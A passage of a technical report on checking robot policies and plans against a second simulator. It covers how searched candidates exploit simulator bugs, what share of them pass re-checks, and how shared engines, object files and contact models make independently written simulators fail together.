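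Whether 6 per cent is low enough depends on how the harm from using an exploiting plan compares with the benefit of using a good one. If the harm would be 20 times as large, accepting a plan is worthwhile only when the chance that it is an exploiting plan is below 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. A plan that passes with a 6 per cent chance would then justify a physical test, but not deployment.

### Estimating how often exploiting candidates pass

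To estimate q, an engineer needs candidates known to exploit simulator bugs. The engineer can produce them by inserting a bug, such as a surface with half the correct friction, into a copy of the first simulator and running the usual search there. If a winner's score drops sharply when the engineer removes the bug, the winner was exploiting it. The engineer then runs these winners in the second simulator and counts how many pass.

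If 1 of 50 passes, the estimate is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval reaches about 11 per cent. At 11 per cent, the contaminated share of the passes above 4 would be 27 per cent instead of 6 per cent. Even this interval is too narrow if the 50 winners all exploit the same bug, because they are then little more than one test. Singh made a similar mistake with 3,200 overlapping trajectories that came from only four independent ones.

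Inserted bugs can also give the wrong q. The engineer puts the bug in only one simulator, so the test leaves out shared errors, which a re-check is least able to catch. Inserting the bug in both would only confirm that shared bugs get through, without showing how common they are. People also tend to insert bugs they can easily imagine, and these may be cruder than the ones a search would find. Restoring old bugs that developers have fixed, such as the PhysX threshold that caused false contacts, is more realistic. But somebody noticed those bugs, so they may still be easier to catch than the ones that remain.

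Adjudicating real cases avoids these problems at a higher cost. Suppose 60 of 200 shortlisted candidates pass the re-check and 140 fail. The engineer adjudicates a random 30 of the passes and finds 3 contaminated, which suggests about 6 among all 60. In a random 35 of the failures, 28 are contaminated, which suggests 112 among all 140. The estimates are

q = 6 / (6 + 112) = 5%

s = 54 / (54 + 28) = 66%.

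The sample of passes is small, so its uncertainty alone means q could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 per cent. The engineer doesn't need q for this shortlist, because the adjudicated passes already show that about 10 per cent are contaminated, but q becomes useful for the next shortlist, provided the next search doesn't find a different kind of exploit.

### An audit of a learned simulator for a walking robot

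Singh's audit re-checked policies from a learned simulator, the Robotic World Model, which predicts the motion of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The simulator's developers had released a trained model, a walking policy and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the model, trained policies inside several versions of it, and then ran those policies in a second simulator, a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot.

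Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes in imagination (inside the learned simulator), but in all 80 episodes in MuJoCo. Their imagined scores were 3.79 to 5.13. A policy trained in the released model scored 2.07 in imagination and fell in 10 per cent of its MuJoCo episodes. Choosing by imagined score would therefore have picked a policy that fell in every MuJoCo episode.

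A fault in the MuJoCo model probably didn't cause the falls. Singh had required in advance that the developers' own policy walk there, and it fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. A gap in the recording may have caused them, since it contains no falls and a network trained on it therefore has no examples of falling. The failed policies had moved into states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those the developers' policy visited.

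The audit also shows why an acceptance rule should require a candidate to do its task. Policies from two badly degraded copies of the released model never fell in MuJoCo, because they stood still. These two simulators ranked third and fourth of nine by the training reward. Singh then introduced a score for following the commanded speed and direction. Standing still scores 0.069 on this measure, and the developers' policy scores 0.942.

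Better predictions did not reliably produce walking policies. A simulator trained on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data predicted MuJoCo's motion more accurately than the released model did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But the developers' policy fell in 39 per cent of imagined episodes in that simulator, compared with none in the released model. Singh traced part of the problem to poorly scaled data and too little training.

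The next experiment made smaller changes by fine-tuning the released model on MuJoCo data to produce 18 copies. All 18 predicted better than the original at 1 and 8 steps, but the policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk, including those from the three copies with the lowest one-step error. Only 2 of the 18 had lower error than the original at 100 steps, the length of the imagined runs used to train the policies.

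Running the developers' policy inside each simulator ranked the original and its copies much better. The results had rank correlations of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. However, the test needs a policy that people already trust, and it may only measure how much a copy differs from the original. Singh's main planned comparisons between prediction checks were inconclusive.

The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and nobody ran the policies on hardware. The MuJoCo model used a simple motor controller in place of a learned one that Singh could not obtain. When Singh replayed recorded commands in the MuJoCo model, its predictions after 100 steps were worse than assuming that the robot's state never changed. The rebuilt simulators whose policies always fell were trained on about 8,000 steps, while the original developers reported using 6 million. These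 failures are good evidence that a policy can exploit a learned simulator without any sign in its imagined score, but they don't show how often this happens in a fully trained simulator.

### Policies trained in one engine and tested in another

Results from hand-written engines can differ just as sharply. Lei and colleagues trained policies to make a simulated humanoid copy 14 recorded movements. A run failed if the humanoid's body parts were, on average, more than half a metre from their target positions. The table gives success rates for policies trained in one engine.

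| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | IsaacSim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

These drops are far too large to be luck, but they don't prove that the policies were exploiting bugs. Lei and colleagues trained the policies without varying masses or friction, so they may just have been sensitive to small differences in physics. The physical tests can't show which explanation is right because they covered only policies trained in several engines.

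In *UniLab*, by contrast, policies for walking, dancing and a wall flip kept a 100 per cent success rate when moved between two engines, and only a shuttle run showed a noticeable drop. Engineers therefore cannot assume the same drop for every robot and task.

The most useful comparisons include a real-world test. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) trained a policy in Isaac Gym, then tested it in OperaSim, which models soil more accurately, and on a real excavator. The policy succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in both tests, while a simple controller and a policy trained with less variation stayed below 20 per cent. OperaSim therefore correctly separated the good policy from the poor ones, although the obstacles were logs and rocks in OperaSim and I-shaped and L-shaped objects in the physical test.

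Training inside a learned simulator doesn't always lead to exploitation. Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, trained a robot-arm policy inside a video-generating world model and used a physics simulator, LIBERO, only to evaluate it. After 200 training steps, the success rate rose from 60.1 to 71.9 per cent in PrimeSim and from 61.7 to 73.2 per cent in LIBERO, so nearly all of the estimated gain also appeared in the second simulator. The training was deliberately short, though, and a longer search might have found simulator errors that this one missed.

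In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), an agent trained in a learned model of a team battle game gradually stopped fighting. This showed up only in the real game, where its kills, deaths and wins fell together, while no measurement inside the model tracked the change. The model was well calibrated on its training games, but in the agent's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as happened.

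### Correcting a winner's score with physical trials

SureSim, which adds the average difference between paired real and simulated runs to a simulated score, can also re-check a top candidate. The engineer has to choose the policy first and then collect the pairs for that policy, because a correction measured on ordinary candidates could be useless for a winner. In the rare-error model, the average error is only 0.0006, but the winner's error may be 6.

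The saving depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones from scene to scene. If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator and average the real trials.

The experiments by Badithela and colleagues fit this pattern. The correlation was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second, and the method saved physical trials for both. When they removed the hardest of four starting positions from the second policy's test, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the method no longer saved trials. The simulator distinguished hard positions from easy ones but couldn't predict the small differences among the easy ones.

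This could be a serious limitation for shortlisted policies. A search tends to produce policies that succeed in nearly every simulated scene, so their simulated results have little variation to correlate with real results. In that case, the extra simulations might save few physical trials or none.

### Using the second simulator during the search

Using a second simulator to reject bad candidates during a search can prevent a lot of wasted effort. Suppose two simulators each have an error that adds 6 to the scores of one candidate in 10,000, and the errors are independent. Searching 100,000 candidates in one simulator almost always returns a winner whose score is inflated by the error. If the search instead ranks each candidate by the lower of its two scores, a candidate benefits only if both errors affect it, which happens to one candidate in 100 million. The chance of an inflated winning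 score then falls to about 0.1 per cent.

But running the winner in the second simulator again then adds almost no evidence, because the search already selected for a high score there. If one candidate in a million triggers an error that both simulators share, a search of 100,000 candidates has about a 9 per cent chance of returning such a candidate, and a search of ten million is almost certain to return one. Running it again in either simulator would not reveal the error.

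A team can cause the same loss of independence without putting the second simulator into the search, by revising each rejected plan and submitting it again. If every version exploits the first simulator and has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing the second, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 64 per cent. The team should therefore record how often it has used the second simulator and take the number of rejected versions into account when it judges a pass. Testing on new scenes in the same simulator would catch a plan tuned to the old scenes, but not one that exploits the simulator's physics.

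Lei and colleagues got some of the benefit of both approaches by training policies in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis together and keeping MuJoCo for the test. The policies succeeded 56.4 per cent of the time in MuJoCo. The paper's headline gain of 52.8 percentage points is over training in IsaacSim alone, while the gain over IsaacGym alone was 6.4 points. But MuJoCo would become a slightly less independent test if a team used these results to choose among the seven combinations of training engines.

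Adding engines to the search takes time and labour. A training step took 2.1 seconds in IsaacGym alone, 2.3 seconds with IsaacSim added and 5.0 seconds with a third engine, because the slowest engine determines the step time. Building and maintaining the connections may be a bigger burden. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), robotics teams often settle on a single "validation sim" because supporting another becomes too expensive.

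A team with only two simulators has to choose between using the second one during the search and saving it to check the shortlist. Saving it works well for a modest search, when a fair share of the shortlist is probably clean. If the search is very large, the shortlist may contain almost no clean candidates, as in the shortlist with scores above 5. The team would then do better to use the second simulator during the search and rely on physical trials, or a borrowed third simulator, for the final check.

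### Good candidates that fail the re-check

A re-check can also reject a good plan because the second simulator is wrong. A plan that slides a box across a table might work in a simulator with accurate friction but fail in one whose friction pyramid makes the box drift to one side. The drop in score would look the same as if the plan had exploited the first simulator.

A second simulator's errors can be largest for the best candidates. Davies and colleagues tested PrimeSim and another world model on eight policies. The other model underestimated the success rates of the three strongest policies, which were 79 to 85 per cent in LIBERO, by 12 to 18 percentage points. A team that used this model for a re-check might wrongly suspect these policies of exploitation because of the model's error. PrimeSim's estimates were within 7 points of the LIBERO results for all eight policies.

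Running trusted candidates through the second simulator gives some protection against rejecting good ones. If they fail, the engineer should repair the translation or the simulator before rejecting anything else. Trusted candidates should resemble the shortlist, since a robot that walks correctly in MuJoCo provides little evidence about how well MuJoCo simulates a jump. The engineer can then estimate how many good candidates the re-check discards by adjudicating a random sample of the rejections. In the example with 140 failures, about 28 were clean, compared with 54 clean candidates that passed.

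If a search finds many good plans, wrongly rejecting a third of them may matter little. It matters more when a rejected plan is much better than the alternatives, and then a physical test may be worth its cost. For a team searching for crashes, a wrong rejection means discarding a real danger, which can also happen with MultiSim and digital siblings.

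## What agreement is worth when simulators share code or assumptions

A re-check works badly if the second simulator makes the same errors as the first. The chance q that an exploiting candidate passes the re-check therefore depends on what the two simulators have in common. Simulators with different names may run the same physics engine, load the same object files or simplify the world in the same way. Even programs that share no code tend to fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for every programmer.

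### Layers that two simulators can share

| Shared layer | Example | Errors that a comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | SAPIEN and Isaac Sim both run PhysX | Bugs in collision detection or in the contact solver |
| Object and scene files | Several engines load the same masses and shapes | A wrong mass, or a solid shape for a hollow cup |
| Contact formulation | Genesis computes contact forces by MuJoCo's method | Wrong friction or softness that comes from the method |
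| Physical abstraction | Both simulators treat bodies as rigid | Effects of bending, wear or delay |
| Training data | Two learned models train on the same recordings | Mistakes about situations missing from the recordings |

Rerunning a plan from SAPIEN in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, seems to be a weak test for contact errors, because Zhou and colleagues found contact artifacts in both simulators. The artifacts occurred in 80 of LingBot-VA's 2,060 runs on RoboTwin, which uses SAPIEN, and in 7 of another policy's 40 runs on RoboDojo, which uses Isaac Sim. On two benchmarks that use MuJoCo, they occurred in only 7 of 700 runs, and no object moved faster than 1.6 metres per second, compared with peaks of 21.8 on RoboTwin and 6.3 on RoboDojo. The tasks and policies differed, so these figures are not a fair comparison of the engines, and nobody has yet traced the artifacts in Isaac Sim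 to their cause.

A product's name doesn't reliably identify its physics engine. According to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend*, Isaac Sim uses PhysX by default but can switch to Newton, an engine that includes MuJoCo's solver. An engineer comparing Isaac Sim with MuJoCo could therefore run nearly the same solver twice. Isaac Lab's *Physics Backends* describes a similar choice in Isaac Lab 3.0, a framework for training robots.

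Engines that load the same object files share any mistakes in them. *RFW-W* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of about a million objects for robot simulators. For the 524,611 rigid objects, an AI model estimated materials, friction, size and mass from pictures. The masses in two exported file formats matched the stored masses to within two parts in a million, but this shows only that the conversion preserved them. If the AI model mistook a steel pan for an aluminium one, every engine that loaded the pan would simulate it as too light.

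Weng and colleagues also dropped normal and solid versions of 31 objects in three engines. The share of drops that passed their test was lower for the solid versions, by 9.25 percentage points in both MuJoCo and Genesis and 7.53 in Isaac Sim, though with so few objects each figure could be off by six or seven points. A library that wrongly stored hollow objects as solid would probably shift the results from all three engines in the same direction by similar amounts, so comparing the engines would reveal little of the error.

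Genesis has its own code, but according to Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model*, it computes contact forces the way MuJoCo does, allowing slight overlaps, and follows MuJoCo's convention for the parameters that set a contact's softness. Genesis finds the contacts in a separate stage, using the algorithms listed in Genesis World's *Rigid collision*. Genesis World's *rigid options* include a MuJoCo-compatibility mode, which is off by default. Comparing the two engines could therefore expose a collision bug in one of them, but it is a poor way to find weaknesses in the soft-contact method they share.

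Two simulators that approximate friction in the same way can agree on a wrong answer. Genesis replaces the true friction cone with a four-sided pyramid that fits inside it, and MuJoCo can do the same. A block that starts sliding at v = 2 metres per second, with a friction coefficient μ of 0.5, should stop after v²/(2μg), or 41 centimetres. If it slides diagonally, midway between two corners of the pyramid, the simulated friction is too weak by a factor of √2 and the block slides 58 centimetres. Two engines whose pyramids are aligned with the same axes would both give 58 centimetres.

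Learned simulators can share training data. Singh's rebuilt simulators of a walking robot all learned from recordings without falls, so comparing them with each other would probably not have exposed their mistakes about falling. Similarly, a network trained on MuJoCo's output learns MuJoCo's errors along with its physics, so its agreement with MuJoCo is no evidence that MuJoCo is right.

### Two smart-home simulators that never disagreed

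*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of smart-home simulators, shows what a shared abstraction can hide. Its failure rates don't carry over to physics engines, because it involves lamps and software delays rather than colliding bodies. The researchers sent 160 commands to real lights under a camera, then replayed them in two simulators, SimuHome and S5-HES. Each trial checked the light after a set delay, as short as 50 milliseconds. S5-HES advances in steps of 100 milliseconds, so in 40 trials it could not determine the light's state after the delay.

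| Requirement | Trials that both simulators passed | Failures among these in the real home |
|---|---|---|
| The system reports the command as complete | 160 | 160 |
| The system reports the right state after the delay | 120 | 0 |
| The light is visibly in the right state after the delay | 120 | 21 |
| The light is in the right state once it has settled | 160 | 0 |

The simulators passed every trial that they could judge, so they never disagreed. But in 21 of the 120 trials that both could judge, the camera showed a light still on after a command to switch it off. Two simulators that never disagree have equal mean and joint error rates, by the identity from the earlier section. Here both rates were 17.5 per cent for the visible state of the light and 100 per cent for reported completion.

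Requiring a pass from both simulators could easily have made S5-HES seem more useful than it was. On the reported state after the delay, 20 of SimuHome's 160 passes were false. All 20 were among the 40 trials that S5-HES could not judge because its clock was too coarse for the fastest checks. Requiring both passes would have lowered the false share from 12.5 per cent to zero, and a team might have wrongly credited S5-HES with catching the errors. On the visible state, the same rule lowered the false share only from 18.75 to 17.5 per cent and excluded a quarter of the trials.

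Real lights take a fraction of a second to respond, and both simulators probably leave this out. But the trials can't show how similar the simulators are in general, because a program that passed everything would also have agreed with both simulators. The errors also depended on the hardware. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the audit in an office and a second home with different devices, they found no false passes for reported completion, reported state or settled state. The relays there reported a change only after the device had confirmed the change.

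### Why separately written programs fail together

Removing every shared layer would still not make errors independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs that different people write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the share of all such programs that fail on input x, which is a measure of how hard x is. If an engineer picks two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

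P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The squared mean is the value you would get by assuming independence. The variance is the excess over that value, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs each have a 50 per cent chance of making any given program fail, and the rest never cause a failure. Each program then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs. If two programs' failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on the same input at a rate of 0.005², or 0.0025 per cent. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25 per cent, which is 100 times higher. Once one program has failed on an input, the chance that the other also fails on it is 50 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

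An exploiting candidate is by definition one that the first simulator gets wrong, so it is more likely than a random candidate to be a hard case. For physics engines, hard cases probably include corner-to-corner contacts and fast collisions. If the second simulator used for a re-check is wrong on 0.5 per cent of ordinary candidates, an engineer who used that figure for q could underestimate it by a factor of 100.

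Adding programs to a majority vote reduces failures less than it would if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for a hypothetical distribution of difficulty that they considered reasonable, in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs then fails about a hundred times less often than one program, whereas assuming independence would predict a more than 100,000-fold improvement. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five needed if they failed independently.

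Voting can even raise the failure rate on the hardest inputs. If 60 per cent of programs fail on some input, a majority vote of three programs fails 65 per cent of the time, and the failure rate approaches 100 per cent as more programs vote. A vote among simulators would fail in the same way if most of them shared a wrong approximation.

The formula describes pairs chosen at random from a population. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input, in which case comparing them would expose every error.

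### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. This mattered in practice because some engineers wanted to test safety-critical software by writing two versions and accepting any output on which they agreed. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

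The programs then ran on a million more random tests. They were very reliable: six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in a thousand. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than this tenfold excess implies. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those tests too. The Irvine program failed 936 tests in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one.

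Subtle mistakes caused the joint failures. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, several students calculated the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. But programs that share a mistake don't always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which loses precision, but this made two or more programs fail together on only eight tests.

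About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that this may be because some parts of a problem are harder, or because testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing does this, well-tested simulators could have fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

The experiment covers one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program, so two programs could fail the same test with different wrong answers, which a comparison would catch. Any mistake that the reference program shared with all the others would have gone uncounted. The result is good evidence against assuming independence, but it does not justify applying its tenfold excess to physics engines.

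### Four engines and 2,257 falling objects

In one of the larger comparisons of physics engines, Weng and colleagues dropped 2,257 objects in PyBullet (a version of the Bullet engine), MuJoCo, Genesis and Isaac Sim, from three heights and in five starting orientations. A drop passed if the object turned no more than 8 degrees, sank no more than a centimetre into the floor, and moved sideways no more than 5 centimetres or a tenth of its size, whichever was greater. An object passed if at least half of its drops did.

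All four engines gave the same verdict on 80.77 per cent of objects. Most of this agreement was on failures, since between 87 and 92 per cent of objects failed in each engine and at least 73 per cent failed in all four. A program that marked every object as a failure would have agreed with PyBullet about as often as the other engines did. The test also measures consistency rather than accuracy, because nobody dropped the real objects, and an object that tips over may be behaving correctly.

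The six disagreement rates allow a check on independence. They range from 5.8 per cent for MuJoCo and Genesis to 13.3 per cent for PyBullet and Genesis. Applying the three-simulator formula to each possible trio gives three estimates of every engine's error rate:

| Engine | Trio without PyBullet | Without MuJoCo | Without Genesis | Without Isaac Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyBullet | – | 8.1% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
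| MuJoCo | 2.3% | – | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Genesis | 3.7% | 6.2% | – | 3.5% |
| Isaac Sim | 7.2% | 4.7% | 4.6% | – |

The figures in each row should differ only by sampling error, but MuJoCo's estimate is 5.0 per cent in the trio with PyBullet and Isaac Sim and 2.3 per cent in the trio with Genesis and Isaac Sim. The ranking also changes. Isaac Sim looks slightly better than MuJoCo in the first trio and much worse in the second.

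The disagreement rates fit two explanations equally well. The more obvious one is that MuJoCo and Genesis share errors because they share a contact method. The other five rates predict that these two engines should disagree on 10.6 per cent of objects, almost twice the observed 5.8 per cent. The second explanation is that PyBullet and Isaac Sim are the pair that shares errors. The other rates predict 16.2 per cent disagreement for them, compared with an observed 12.1 per cent.

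The arithmetic can't separate these explanations. If the engines err independently, 1 − 2d for a pair, where d is the pair's disagreement rate, is the product of one factor for each engine. Four engines can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two values of 1 − 2d should give the same answer for each split. The product is 0.67 when MuJoCo is paired with Genesis and PyBullet with Isaac Sim, but 0.60 for the other two splits. So the excess agreement is between MuJoCo and Genesis, between PyBullet and Isaac Sim, or both, and the product can't show which because it includes both pairs.

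The errors of MuJoCo and Genesis may in fact be independent. The three-simulator formula assumes that false passes and false fails are equally common, which is doubtful when so few objects pass. A check that drops this assumption, and instead compares how strongly each pair's verdicts vary together, predicts that MuJoCo and Genesis will disagree on about 9 per cent of objects. That is still above the observed 5.8 per cent, but a rough calculation suggests the remaining gap could be chance. The table shows that at least one of the formula's assumptions fails, but not which one. Genesis's documentation gives good reason to suspect shared errors, but only an independent source of correct answers could confirm them.

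### Counting effectively independent simulators

For numerical scores, an engineer can express dependence as an effective number of simulators. Suppose N simulators have errors with the same variance, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. Averaging their scores then reduces the random error as much as averaging

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent simulators would. Four simulators with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than two.

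Climate scientists face this problem on a larger scale, because many climate models descend from common code. They trace which models share components, and they sometimes give less weight to models whose results are nearly identical. Both ideas could carry over to robot simulators, but ρ describes errors, so estimating it requires the right answers. Climate scientists can at least compare their models with past observations. Similar results alone don't show that two simulators share errors, since both may be accurate, and giving them less weight would then penalise accuracy.

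### Ways to reduce shared errors

The cheapest step is to record where each simulator comes from. A useful record covers:

- the engine, its version and the solver that was active during the run
- the source of the object files, including who or what estimated the masses
- the contact method and its settings
- the training data of any learned part
- whether anyone tuned one simulator to match the other.

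Such a record would show when Isaac Sim and MuJoCo run the same solver. It can't show how often two simulators fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs demonstrate, and it may miss sharing that nobody wrote down. According to MuJoCo's documentation, many popular engines rely on poorly documented shortcuts in their contact calculations, and two engines could easily use the same shortcut.

A more ambitious step is to choose a second simulator for its differences. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and showed that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure. If input x defeats a share θ_A(x) of programs written by method A and θ_B(x) of those written by method B, then for one program of each kind

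P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Two programs written by different methods may fail together less often than independent ones would, because the covariance between the methods' failure rates can be negative. For two programs written by the same method, the corresponding term is a variance, which can't be negative. The benefit depends on the methods failing on different inputs. Suppose each method has a 50 per cent failure rate on 1 per cent of inputs and never fails on the rest. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If they share half of their hard inputs, the programs fail together on 0.125 per cent of all inputs, which is still 50 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

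The earlier shortlist of 977 contaminated and 317 clean candidates shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a tenth of the contaminated candidates exploit an error that the second simulator shares, so they always pass. The other contaminated candidates pass 2 per cent of the time, and clean candidates pass 90 per cent of the time. About 29 per cent of the candidates that pass are then contaminated. Running those candidates in a third simulator with the same error reduces this share only to 28 per cent. A third simulator without the error, which passes only 2 per cent of contaminated candidates whether or not they exploit it, reduces the share to about 1 per cent.

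How the simulators should differ depends on the plan. For a plan that relies on a firm grip, an engineer might pair MuJoCo, which uses soft contacts, with an engine that uses hard ones. Both would still treat the gripper as rigid, so a plan that squeezes a soft bottle needs a simulator in which bodies can bend. More varied simulators also produce more discrepancies that come from defensible modelling choices.

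Exact solutions can be used to test an engine without a second simulator. The formula for the sliding block gives 41 centimetres independently of any engine, so comparing engines with it would expose the friction pyramid even if they all used one. Similar formulas exist for a falling ball, a swinging pendulum and a collision between two balls. They cover only simple scenes, and an engine that matches all of them may still fail when five objects collide at once. The formulas also rest on assumptions. The block formula assumes Coulomb's law, so comparing an engine with it can't show that a real rubber block deviates from that law.

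A physical measurement can expose errors in any layer, including the physical abstraction, but the instrument has to be reliable. Before each session, Zhan and colleagues required their camera to distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one by a clear margin. Two early sessions failed this kind of check because of daylight in the room. At the office and the second home, the cameras could not time changes of less than a second, so the team drew no conclusion about the shortest delays there.

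A modest number of measurements can also show which agreements to distrust. Zhan and colleagues calculated how often passes had failed on real lights, for each requirement and for switching on and off. They fixed these rates before testing a new arrangement in which a door sensor controlled a lamp. In all 11 sessions, the rates predicted failures better than a baseline that ignored the requirement. But in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting, a simple table of each device's past delays predicted failures better still. The measurements came from only one home, so an engineer will probably need to repeat them elsewhere.

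### What agreement still rules out

Agreement between two simulators is evidence against errors in the parts they don't share. SAPIEN and Isaac Sim both run PhysX, but if a plan succeeds in both, its success is unlikely to come from a mistake in converting the scene for one of them. If the plan also works in MuJoCo, its success probably doesn't depend on a PhysX bug such as the false contact with thin walls. If all three simulators loaded the same object files, a mass in those files could still be wrong.

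How much a match rules out also depends on what the engineer compares. Two simulators that are each wrong on an independent 5 per cent of cases will give the same wrong verdict on 0.25 per cent of cases. When both are wrong, they are much less likely to agree by accident on an object's final position. If each simulator's error in that position is equally likely to be anything up to a metre in either direction along a line, two unrelated errors will fall within a centimetre of each other only about 1 per cent of the time.

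When two simulators produce closely matching trajectories, the main remaining concern is errors in the layers they share, so the next test can target those layers. If MuJoCo and Genesis agree closely on a plan that slides a box across a table, running it in a third engine with the same friction pyramid would add little. Sliding a real box across a real table, once along each edge and once diagonally, would test the friction model that both engines assume.
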